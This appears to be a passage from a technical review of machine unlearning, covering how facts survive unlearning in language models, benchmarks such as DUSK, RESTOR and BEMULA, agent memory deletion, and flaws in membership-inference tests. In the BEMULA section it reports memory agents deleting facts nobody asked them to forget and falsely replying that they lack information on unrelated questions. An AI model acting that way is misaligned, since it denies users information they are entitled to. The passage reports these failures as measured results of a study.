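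One study applied several unlearning methods to a small Llama model, using an existing set of training questions. One method was representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations for the forget set in a random direction. After RMU, direct questions recovered 4 per cent of the facts, direct and indirect questions together recovered 80 per cent, and reverse questions recovered 100 per cent. After negative preference optimisation, direct questions recovered 16 per cent and reverse questions 92 per cent. Adding reverse questions to the training data reduced recovery through reverse questions to zero for negative preference optimisation, but only to 96 per cent for RMU. A method may therefore fail on reverse questions only because its training data did not include them.

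These figures also need a baseline, because a model that had never read about the disaster might sometimes guess correctly. Only a few space shuttles ever flew, and a fact counted as known if the model answered any of 15 versions of the question correctly.

### Forgetting a person

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, extended the idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They invented 60 people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and relationships, and trained models on questions about these people. They tried to remove five of the people from the models and tested four ways of reaching what the models had learned: from a person to an attribute, from an attribute or record to a person, from one image to another of the same person, and from a combination of clues to a person or relationship.

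The clearest result concerns pairs of people and attributes that the models had originally answered correctly in both directions. After unlearning with a method that changed only the language side of three Qwen models, the models could still supply the attribute when given the person for 4 to 40 per cent of the pairs, depending on the size of the model. They could name the person when given the attribute for 60 to 100 per cent. A developer who asked only "What was Ana Ruiz's job?" could miss that the model still correctly answers "Who was the harbour master?"

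Other results are less convincing. Sun and colleagues report that reducing one kind of leak can increase another. Their evidence is that the rate at which one model identified two images as the same person rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and 92.5 per cent after unlearning. But every pair in this test showed the same person, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. The rate also rose for the people the model was supposed to remember, from 34 per cent to between 54 and 74 per cent. The unlearning may simply have made the model answer yes more often.

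The models' scores before they had learned about any of the 60 people also affect how to interpret their scores after unlearning. On questions that combined several clues, the largest Qwen model scored 33 per cent after unlearning, but it had scored 29 per cent before learning anything about these people, so its result is weak evidence of a leak. The middle-sized model scored 76 per cent after unlearning, up from 24 per cent at the start, which is much better evidence that the method failed.

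### Suppression mistaken for erasure

A model might fail every version of every question and still hold the answers. One way to check whether it does is to train it further on text that does not contain them. Singh and colleagues did this with models that had unlearned historical facts. One model revealed 2 per cent of the facts after gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and 51 per cent after further fine-tuning on unrelated material. The new text could not have taught the model these dates, names and places, so the model must have kept much of the information.

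Results varied widely between methods. The score rose from 12 to 14 per cent with RMU, and from 0 to 3 per cent with Singh and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to reply "No idea". A small rise is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a large rise is that they remained, because facts that stay hidden after one kind of fine-tuning might return after another.

A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) present a theorem about why an answer could remain there and try to extract the answer.

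### Why the output can hide what the model holds

In its last step, a language model turns the activations of its final layer, called its hidden state, into a score for every possible token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Some changes to the hidden state may only shift every score by the same amount. If a model represented "harbour master" through such a change, its output would not show it.

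The theorem expresses this in two bounds. Let *S* be the sensitive content, *R* the hidden state, *Z* the next token, and *C* the prompt with any text generated so far. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Under some assumptions about random variation,

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*/*τ*²)

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ *ε*² *V*

Both bounds concern one direction in which the hidden state can change. *N* and *V* are two measures of how much the state's average position along that direction varies with the content, *τ*² is the amount of random variation along it, and *ε* is the output layer's sensitivity to it. If *N* is 15 times *τ*², the hidden state carries at least two bits about the content, enough to choose between four equally likely answers. If *ε* is zero, the next token carries no information about the content. A method that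 changes only the output layer could therefore keep an answer out of the output completely without removing any of it from the hidden state.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that existing methods cause it. The two bounds also measure slightly different things, because the output bound holds the prompt fixed and the hidden-state bound does not. A hidden state contains information about the question. If certain questions tend to have certain answers, that information also counts towards the hidden-state bound, even if the model has never learned the answer.

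Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove the basic point more simply for classifiers. They take a retrained model and, only for inputs from the forget set, add a component to its hidden state that has no effect on the output layer's result. The altered model gives exactly the same outputs as the retrained one, but its hidden states differ on the forget set.

### Reading answers from hidden layers

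Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden answers by training a separate decoder for each layer of each unlearned model. Each decoder was a copy of the model's output layer, further trained to produce the forget set's answers from the hidden states of the layer being tested. They trained the decoders on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested them on the other 20 per cent. Unlike a probe that chooses between fixed options, a decoder can write out an answer.

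One question from MUSE's news articles was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After negative preference optimisation, the model output 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. After two related methods, the model output 2001 and 2000, and the decoder again produced 2005. A test that checked only the outputs would have counted the fact as forgotten in all three cases.

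The wider results followed a similar pattern:

- On TOFU, decoders recovered more correct answers from the hidden layers of almost all the unlearned models than the models gave in their outputs.
- On MUSE's news articles, the models reproduced little of the original text, but decoders at several layers recovered substantially more. Decoders in the last few layers also answered factual questions better than the models did.
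- On WMDP's biology questions, rewritten to require free answers, three methods left almost no hazardous content in the output, but decoders still recovered a good deal. RMU had the best multiple-choice score of the three methods compared, at 31.2 per cent, yet leaked more than the other two when decoders wrote out answers.

The unlearned models' outputs sometimes revealed more than the paper's argument suggests. On MUSE's factual questions, the original model scored 63.7, and the models unlearned by existing methods still scored between 38.7 and 53.4. On TOFU, the original model answered only 26.7 per cent of questions correctly, and the unlearned ones answered between 15.6 and 22.4 per cent correctly. In those tests, the decoders mostly recovered more of what the outputs already revealed. The outputs scored near zero only on the exact news text, for some methods, and on the free-form biology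 answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, which trains decoders to find the answers while training the model to make the decoders fail. They claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table shows 13 per cent correct answers. On the news articles, the remedy at first did about as well as existing methods. After further training on part of the forget set, its score for exact text rose to 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the best existing method.

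### The missing retrained model

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original model, but did not run the decoders on a retrained model. They could have done so for two of the three benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, which both use retrained models in their scoring. Without results from a retrained model, a correct answer from a decoder could have at least three explanations other than incomplete erasure.

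The model may have learned the fact from another source. Newspapers around the world reported that Elton John and David Furnish entered into a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never been trained on the BBC article could still have placed the stag party in that year. The decoder's answer shows that the model's hidden states can lead to "2005", but not that the information came from the article.

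The decoder may also have learned facts about the authors from its own training. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and if the researchers divided the questions at random, the decoder would have trained on about 16 of them. Training on an author's birthplace and genre could help it predict the titles or prizes in the remaining questions. Finally, some answers are easy to guess, and any fluent continuation of a news article will share some words with the original.

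The result is still useful, because decoders trained in the same way did worse on some unlearned models than on others, so they were not supplying all the answers themselves. The decoder results and the return of facts after unrelated fine-tuning make it likely that several common methods suppress facts instead of erasing them. But the amount that remains is unknown, because nobody tested the same decoders on a model that had never trained on the forget set.

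### Comparing internal states with retraining

Yong and colleagues made this comparison, although with image classifiers. They trained a model to recognise ten kinds of object, tried seven methods of making it forget one of them (aeroplanes), and trained ten other models without any pictures of aeroplanes. With five of the methods, the model recognised almost no aeroplanes and still classified at least 96 per cent of other images correctly, so these methods would have passed an ordinary test.

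The researchers then froze each model and trained a probe to recognise all ten classes from the model's internal states. The probe's training data included labelled aeroplanes.

| Model | Aeroplanes recognised by the model | Aeroplanes recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
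| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The probe recognised 45 per cent of the aeroplanes from the states of a retrained model that had never seen one in training, whereas guessing would give 10 per cent. Features that a model learns from birds and ships presumably also help to identify aeroplanes. An investigator who compared the probe only with guessing would have wrongly concluded that the retrained model retained information from training on aeroplanes. For SSD, the probe's accuracy was 60 percentage points above guessing but only 25 points above its accuracy on the retrained model. The results from Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders also need to be compared with those from a retrained model.

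An unlearned model can also match the retrained model on one measure and differ from it on another. SCRUB nearly matches it in the table, but Yong and colleagues also compared which images each model represented as similar, scoring the agreement between models from 0 to 1. On pictures of aeroplanes, retrained models scored about 0.80 against each other. SCRUB scored 0.52 against them, lower than the original model's 0.58, and all seven unlearned models fell outside the range of chance variation among retrained models.

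Such a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model has retained anything about aeroplanes. One method scored only 0.02 on this scale, but it had also reduced the model's accuracy on the other nine classes to 28 per cent, so the internal states differed mainly because the method had damaged the model. For stronger evidence of leftover information, the researchers showed the models five aeroplanes and measured how long they took to relearn the class. The seven retrained models that succeeded needed 44 to 48 passes through the training data, whereas models unlearned with SSD needed 25 to 35. Models unlearned with Amnesiac never relearned the class in the time allowed, even though the probe had easily identified it from their internal states.

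### Surviving facts and source traces

The language-model experiments tested for the forgotten facts themselves. Reverse questions, further fine-tuning and decoders are all ways to recover an answer such as "2005" from the model. If a decoder recovered "harbour master" from a model that had supposedly forgotten Ruiz, it would have found a suppressed fact, not a source trace.

MUSE's verbatim score comes closer to measuring an effect of the source, since it covers the article's wording as well as its facts, but it doesn't separate the words that state a fact from the rest. The image experiments compare the unlearned model's internal states with those of a retrained model, but a class of pictures has no facts that a developer could remove while leaving the pictures' other effects in place. These studies give good reason to suspect that facts survive unlearning, but very little evidence about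 whether a source leaves traces after its facts are removed.

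## Deleting a source whose facts are also known from elsewhere

Suppose a shipping magazine that the developer may keep using had also reported that Ana Ruiz was the harbour master. A retrained model would still name her job, and so should an unlearned one. A test that counts every correct answer as a failure would mark the unlearned model down and reward a model that had lost a fact the developer was entitled to keep.

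### Four possible outcomes

After an attempt to remove the article, the model may still give the fact, retain a source trace, do both, or do neither.

| | Source trace gone | Source trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fact kept | Matches retraining if another document states the fact; suits copyright | Little has changed; suits no purpose |
| Fact gone | Matches retraining if no other document states the fact; suits privacy and corrupted data | Good enough for hazardous knowledge |

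A recall test can distinguish the two rows but not the two columns. The right outcome depends on why the developer has to remove the article.

To protect privacy, unlearning has to remove the fact regardless of which source the model learned it from. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to erasure only in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The right therefore concerns information about Ruiz, whichever document contains it, and a successful request from her would put the magazine's report in the forget set too. But an exception for freedom of expression and information might well protect news about a public post.

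Source traces can also matter for privacy. Anyone who could tell that a model had trained on a clinic's patient list naming Ruiz would learn something about her health from that alone. But *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no clear consensus on what it means to delete a data point from a model.

Copyright protects the newspaper's wording, not the news. Article 2(8) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not protect news of the day or miscellaneous facts that are mere items of press information. The developer therefore needs to stop the model from reproducing the article but can let it keep naming Ruiz's job. If the newspaper were the only source, retraining without the article would remove the fact too, which is more than copyright requires. A publisher who objects to any use of its articles in training might still want every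 trace removed.

The danger of hazardous knowledge doesn't depend on its source. If two papers describe how to make a toxin, a model retrained without one of them is just as dangerous. The developer has to remove the method itself, and it does little harm if the model retains a slight trace of one paper's phrasing.

Corrupted data requires the most complete removal. Unlearning should remove the false statements, undo any other damage the documents did, and restore what the model knew before.

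### The same facts told in different styles

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built *DUSK*, a benchmark in which the document to be deleted shares most of its facts with documents that stay. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and 20 facts about each, then write profiles of them in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report and a numbered list. For example, the timeline mentions that Professor Tadao Miyashimizu enjoys ikebana, Japanese flower arranging, "outside of his professional life", while the list gives ikebana as item 11, under "Personal Interests".

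The researchers arranged the profiles into five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time, and the other 60 appear in one document each, 12 per document. The developer has to remove one document, so the model should forget the 12 professors who appear only in that document and remember the other 108.

Seven measures assess the result:

- **Exact wording:** how closely the model continues passages from the deleted document.
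- **Unique forgotten facts:** answers about the 12 professors who appear only in that document.
- **Shared facts:** answers about the 60 professors who appear in every document.
- **Unique retained facts:** answers about professors who appear only in one of the other documents.
- **General ability:** the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and bias.
- **Privacy leakage:** how familiar the deleted document seems to the model, relative to a retrained model. The retrained model scores 0, and a negative score means the document is still too familiar.
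- **Retain deviation:** how far the model's familiarity with the retained documents has moved from the retrained model's.

Jeung and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and applied nine unlearning methods. Three used gradient ascent (GA): alone, with further training on the retained documents, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on those documents (KL). Three more used negative preference optimisation (NPO) in the same ways, and a seventh used representation misdirection (RMU). The eighth, the task vector method, trained the model further on the document to be deleted, measured how the weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original weights. The ninth, task arithmetic for unlearning (TAU), first applied gradient ascent to the passages the model had memorised best, then subtracted a task vector.

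| Model | Exact wording | Unique forgotten facts | Shared facts | Unique retained facts | General ability | Privacy leakage | Retain deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 | −100.0 | 0.5 |
| Retrained | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GA | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 86.1 | 25.9 |
| GA + retain training | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 | 128.0 | 13.9 |
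| GA + KL | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 | 107.8 | 19.3 |
| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 | −45.0 | 6.4 |
| NPO + retain training | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| NPO + KL | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 | −98.6 | 0.1 |
| Task vector | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 193.8 | 49.0 |
| TAU | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 | 114.8 | 47.2 |

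No method came close to the retrained model. They all left much more of the unique facts than retraining did and destroyed a large part of the shared facts. With every method except RMU, the model lost a larger proportion of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the retained documents, although it had been trained on five versions of the shared facts. This is probably because the methods target the text of the deleted document, which also contains the shared facts.

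Some of this damage follows from how the researchers ran the test. They stopped each method after the first pass through the data that brought its score for unique retained facts below 70, so every method had to do substantial damage before they measured it. The methods are also hard to rank, because some scores had dropped to about 50 by then and others were just under 70. But the stopping rule doesn't explain why the shared facts were usually damaged more than the unique retained ones.

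An ordinary recall test would also be misleading here. If a test covered all 72 professors in the deleted document equally, the retrained model would score about 83, because 60 of them also appear elsewhere. TAU would score about 33. Since lower recall would count as better unlearning, TAU would rank far above exact retraining, although it wiped out two thirds of the facts it should have kept.

A low score for exact wording can mislead in the same way. The retrained model scored 35.5 even though its training data left out the deleted document, presumably because that data included most of the same facts and similar profiles. Seven of the nine methods scored lower. A model that continues a passage less accurately than the retrained model has lost more than the document's wording, although Jeung and colleagues treat lower scores as better.

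*DUSK* is less informative about source traces than its design suggests. It measures wording separately from facts, but no method removed the unique facts, so the results cannot show whether the wording would remain after those facts were gone. It also cannot test for lingering style because, according to the detailed description of the data, each document presents its 12 unique professors in all five styles. A retrained model therefore learns every style from the remaining documents.

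### How much existing questions cover

*DUSK* makes the overlap between documents explicit, but real collections contain overlap that nobody planned. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, looked for such overlap in MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. They used a program to turn the text into simple facts, each relating two things, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". They then checked which facts MUSE's questions covered and which also appeared in the data the model was supposed to keep.

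| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Covered by MUSE's questions | 193 (0.8%) | 2,922 (7.1%) |
| Facts left after removing those also in the retain set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Of these, covered by MUSE's questions | 102 (0.6%) | 473 (1.7%) |

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. The overlap was higher among the facts that MUSE's questions covered, at 47 per cent for news and 84 per cent for books.

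These percentages are rough. When people checked a sample, they judged 76 per cent of the extracted news facts and 61 per cent of the book facts to be accurate. Jiang and colleagues also counted a fact as covered if a question mentioned the same two things, even if it asked about a different relation, so the true coverage is probably lower still. The overlap is probably larger than they found, because they counted only exact matches and would miss a fact that the retain set expressed differently.

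Jiang and colleagues then generated questions about the news data, 126,224 with the overlapping facts and 69,609 without them. Removing the overlap reduced the number of fully correct answers from unlearned models by 71 to 73 per cent, partly because there were fewer questions. The share of questions answered fully correctly fell from 11–14 per cent to 5–7 per cent. Leaving the overlap in therefore roughly doubled the apparent failure rate of unlearning. They write at one point that overlap makes unlearning look more effective, but their figures show that it makes unlearning look less effective.

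Comparing the forget and retain sets does not find every other source of a fact. One example question asks when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. The model could have learned the answer, 1472, in its original training, before it saw either set. The audit did not include a retrained model to show how often this happens.

### Recovering what a model knew before

When a source is wrong, a model can stop repeating its claim without recovering the correct answer. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether unlearning restores correct answers. They took a Llama-3 8B model that correctly answered 65 per cent of questions about 50 people and other subjects, and trained it on 3,000 passages containing false statements, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Accuracy fell to between 44 and 51 per cent, and it fell further when they mixed in more true material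 about other subjects.

Negative preference optimisation raised accuracy to between 63 and 65 per cent, which almost completely reversed the damage. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to between 33 and 42 per cent. In one version of the experiment, the researchers looked at the questions that the model had answered correctly before the corruption and incorrectly after it:

| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
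|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

The three methods would score 94, 89 and 88 per cent on a test that checked only whether the false answer was gone, yet one of them restored the truth more than three times as often as another.

The unlearning methods had no access to documents with the correct answers, so the corrupted model must still have held the true facts, which the false documents had suppressed. This should help a developer undo such damage, but the experiment may make it look too easy. The researchers used low-rank adaptation for both the corruption and the unlearning, so the true facts may have remained intact in the original weights, underneath a removable adjustment. A model whose original training included the false documents would have no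 clean version to return to.

Recovery also depended on the kind of corruption and on how well the model had learned the facts. The model usually recovered people's citizenship and languages, but often not their awards or causes of death. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of their subjects, so that every "John", for example, became "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and no method raised it above 33.

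The false statements also made the model worse at answering the same kinds of question about subjects they did not target. This damage is a source trace, and a developer who checked only the documents' own claims would miss it.

### Removing a scientific claim

Retracted research is a natural case of corrupted data. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses claims from papers in Dolma, an open collection of text used to train the OLMo models. The claims are in three sets, covering computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The retracted set contains 141 claims from 91 papers.

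For each claim, the researchers wrote up to eight questions in different formats and split them into two groups. They trained the model to forget one group and tested it on both. If unlearning removes the claim itself, performance should fall on both groups. If it removes only the answers to the questions used in training, performance on the other group should hardly change.

The second pattern was much more common. With OLMo and the computer science papers, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set lowered the share of exact answers from 94 to 58 per cent in the targeted group and from 89 to 88 per cent in the other. With the retracted papers, the share fell from 88 to 45 per cent in the targeted group and from 85 to 78 per cent in the other.

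Llama 3 was an exception when the researchers used negative preference optimisation with a retain set. After it unlearned one group of questions about retracted papers, exact answers in the other group fell from 76 to 13 per cent. But its score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 65 to 51. The examples include true-or-false questions and multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model without the facts should get at least about a quarter right by chance. The 13 per cent score therefore doesn't look like the result of missing facts alone.

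Paul and colleagues chose forget and retain sets with little similarity between them, so they did not test what happens when other papers repeat the claim. Retracted findings often survive in reviews and in later papers that cite them, and a model retrained without the original could learn them from there. Forgetting may also not be the best outcome. A model that can report both the claim and its retraction is more useful to someone asking about the finding than a model that has no record of it, but this requires keeping both the fact and its source.

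### When the episode is a stored entry

A model's weights don't store an article as a separate record. But many agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, also keep written records of past conversations and retrieve relevant entries before they answer. Each episode is stored as an entry that a program can find and delete.

Deletion can still fail if copies of the entry, or conclusions drawn from it, remain elsewhere. Suppose an agent saves the article about Ruiz and later writes a summary that includes the note "For moorings, contact Ana Ruiz, the harbour master." If the user has the article deleted, the summary remains, so the agent can still state Ruiz's job, but nothing in its records shows where the information came from. In source amnesia, too, a person keeps a fact but loses its source, although here the cause is a missing file.

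In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle requests to forget. Their October 2026 benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long simulated conversation histories between a user and an assistant, containing 135 requests to forget something. Each history has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew that fact in the control version, so never storing the fact doesn't count as forgetting it.

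The researchers tested six memory systems, as well as some models given the full history with no separate memory. They used three underlying models without retraining them. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent). The standard is strict because the agent had to answer every question about a request correctly and also remember the unrelated facts that the benchmark checks. With roughly a dozen questions per request, even an agent that got each one right 80 per cent of the time would usually fail.

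The scores on individual questions were poor too. Mem0, a widely used memory system, recalled 90 per cent of the target facts with GPT-5.6 Luna when nobody had asked it to forget them. After it was asked to forget them, it got credit for forgetting on only 8.5 per cent of the questions. The best memory system, LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 41 per cent.

The failures had different causes. The simplest system had no way to delete anything and stored the request to forget as one more entry. Another compressed each stretch of conversation into notes that it never edited. Some systems kept the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy left the others in place. Replacing an old fact with a new one seemed to work better, but the systems often still revealed the old value under indirect or manipulative questioning.

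Other systems removed too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when given the full history, failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, replying to 66 of them that it did not have the information. In a test that checked only the forgotten facts, such refusals would have counted as successes.

### Conclusions and the entries behind them

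In some BEMULA requests, the user asks the agent to forget a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from two or more stored facts. No entry contains the conclusion, so the agent cannot forget it by deleting the entry that states it. If the agent keeps all the facts, it can work out the conclusion again, so it must give up at least one of them or refrain from drawing the inference. BEMULA checks only whether the conclusion is gone, not whether the underlying facts survive.

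The opposite problem is a conclusion that remains after its evidence is deleted. Preventing this requires a record of which entries each conclusion came from. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a system that links every summary and other derived note to the entries behind it. When a user has an entry deleted, the system immediately blocks it from retrieval, follows the links, and removes the notes that depended on that entry alone. It keeps notes that other entries still support.

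However, counting the remaining entries is not always enough. If two articles each state that Ruiz is the harbour master, a note of her job should survive the deletion of either one. But suppose one article says that Ruiz is the harbour master, and another says that the harbour master lives at 4 Quay Street. If the agent notes that Ruiz lives there, that note depends on both articles and should be deleted if either one is, even though one supporting entry remains. The system would have to record whether the entries support a note separately or only together.

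### When an entry restores a fact removed from the weights

An agent can also store the same fact in two places, the model's weights and the written record. If a developer clears only one of them, the fact can come back from the other, which Wang and colleagues call "backflow". If an entry about Ruiz remains, the agent can retrieve it and the model can copy her job from it, even if the developer has thoroughly removed the fact from the weights. If the weights still hold the fact, the model may mention it in a conversation that the agent then saves as a new entry.

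Their method clears the written record first and then changes the weights. It trains the model normally on the retain set, and trains it to respond to forget-set questions like a model with random weights. A retrained model would not respond to those questions this way.

They tested the method on medical exam questions, with 100 questions to forget. On one exam, the results were:

| | Forgotten questions answered correctly | Unseen questions answered correctly |
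|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Written record cleared | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights changed | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Changing the weights and clearing the record lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only about one percentage point more than changing the weights alone, which is within the variation between runs. These figures are therefore little evidence of backflow, and Wang and colleagues demonstrate it directly only in a supplementary case study.

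The target is also doubtful, because medical knowledge comes from many sources. The original model did about as well on questions it had never seen as on those it was meant to forget. A model never trained on the forgotten questions might therefore also answer about 90 per cent correctly, in which case a score of 73 is further from the retraining standard than the original score. One result on another exam is evidence against this. When the written record was rebuilt from the retained entries alone, with the weights unchanged, the model scored 72 per cent on the forgotten questions and 90 per cent on unseen ones. That gap is hard to explain if the two sets of questions are otherwise alike.

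Another benchmark from October 2026, *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues), seems at first to provide clearer evidence that stored entries bring facts back. Lin and colleagues gave models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors access to a written memory, a search tool or both, and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Adding memory raised the scores on the forgotten authors in five of six models, with the largest increase from 16.8 to 30.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights.

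However, according to a note on their system diagram, neither the memory nor the search tool contained any record of the forgotten authors. If so, the models cannot have found the missing facts there. The retrieved entries about other authors may have led the models to phrase their answers in the dataset's usual way, which would increase the number of shared words without making the answers correct.

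The search tool lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9 per cent, but it lowered the score on the retained authors almost as much, from 34.9 to 17.3. With the tool, one of the two base models returned an empty answer in up to 58 per cent of cases. The lower scores are therefore not evidence of better forgetting. To measure how much forgotten knowledge a stored entry restores, researchers would need to run the same unlearned model with and without an entry about the forgotten author in its memory.

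## Whether traces of a source survive unlearning

A developer who has removed the Ruiz article can look for traces of it without asking the model about Ruiz. The usual method is membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that most such tests compare how a model responds to its training texts with how it responds to new ones. For language models, testers often use perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token and rises with prediction error. If a model predicts the Ruiz article unusually well, it may have been trained on the article.

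### How to read a membership score

To check unlearning, a developer scores every text in the forget set and in a comparison group that the model never trained on. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a text picked at random from the forget set has a higher score than one picked at random from the comparison group.

Suppose a lower score means the text is more familiar, and two deleted articles score 0.7 and 0.9 while two new ones score 0.8 and 1.0. If each deleted article is paired with each new one, the deleted article has the higher score in only one of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.25. A result near 0 would mean the deleted articles were still much more familiar to the model than new ones. A result near 1 would mean the model predicted them worse than new ones, as it might after too much gradient ascent. A result of 0.5 means the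 scores do not separate the two groups. Researchers commonly interpret this as forgetting, because a model that had never trained on the deleted articles should score them like any other new text.

A score near 0.5 may also come from a test that is too weak to detect anything. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) gives this as a reason for not using membership inference. Existing tests barely beat guessing on large language models because the models train on enormous collections for only a few passes, and because new texts often closely resemble the training texts. The best tests require training up to hundreds of extra models on different parts of the data, which is infeasible at this scale. A model that had never unlearned the Ruiz article might therefore also score close to 0.5.

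Also, if the comparison group is poorly chosen, even a model that never trained on the deleted texts may score far from 0.5.

### A test that rejected exact retraining

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, looked for this problem by running a membership test on models retrained without the forget set. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same base models on 800 of those texts, leaving out the 200 in the forget set. They did this three times for each model with abstracts of scientific papers from ArxivMIA, and three times with book excerpts from BookMIA.

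Some texts are easier to predict than others, so they divided each text's prediction error by the error of the base model, before any fine-tuning:

membership score = (error of the tested model on the text) / (error of the base model on the text)

If fine-tuning lowers the error on a passage from 3.0 to 2.4, the score is 0.8. Gulati and Wunder decided in advance to count a comparison as valid only if the retrained models averaged between 0.45 and 0.55. The retrained models had never fine-tuned on the forget set, so any score outside that range had to come from a flaw in the test.

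| ROC-AUC after exact retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Book passages, original comparison group | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Book passages, comparison group from the same pool | not tested | 0.523 |

The abstracts passed but the books failed badly, so a developer who trusted the book test would have concluded that exact retraining had not removed the passages.

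The comparison group caused the problem, at least for Qwen. Both collections label each text by whether it was probably in earlier language models' training data. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the texts labelled as probable training data. They first drew the comparison group from the other texts, which came from different books. Fine-tuning on the 800 retained passages would have taught the model something about the whole pool of books they came from, including the 200 passages it never saw. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison group with unused passages from that pool, the score for the same retrained Qwen models rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

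Similarly, a model trained on all of a newspaper's archive except the Ruiz article would predict that article better than articles from an unfamiliar newspaper. A fair test would compare the Ruiz article with other articles from the same newspaper that the model has not seen.

Gulati and Wunder made this repair after seeing the failure and tried it on only one of the two models. The new comparison passages matched the deleted ones in both source and probable presence in earlier training data, so the result does not show which of these mattered. Checking only the base models would also have missed the problem, because both collections scored about 0.46 before fine-tuning.

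### Damage that looks like forgetting

Even with a fair comparison group, a model can reach 0.5 because unlearning has left it producing gibberish. Such a model predicts every text badly, so its scores don't distinguish the deleted texts from new ones. Gulati and Wunder therefore added two requirements.

The targeted shift compares the effect of unlearning with the effect of retraining. Let *F* be the forget set and *P* the set of texts being tested, which is either the forget set or the retain set:

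shift on *P* = (error on *P* after unlearning − error on *P* before) / (error on *F* after retraining − error on *F* before)

On the forget set, a shift of 0 means the error has not changed, and 1 means it has risen as much as it does with retraining. A method passes if its shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2, in either direction, on the retain set. Suppose the error on the forget set is 2.0 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after retraining. A method that raises it to 2.3 has a shift of 0.75. If the same method raises the error on the retain set from 2.0 to 2.05, its shift there is about 0.13, so it passes.

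The utility requirement allows perplexity to rise by at most 10 per cent on either retained or held-out texts. The model in the example passes on its retained texts, where perplexity rises by about 5 per cent. A model has to meet the membership, shift and utility requirements together. Gulati and Wunder judged each of the three training runs separately.

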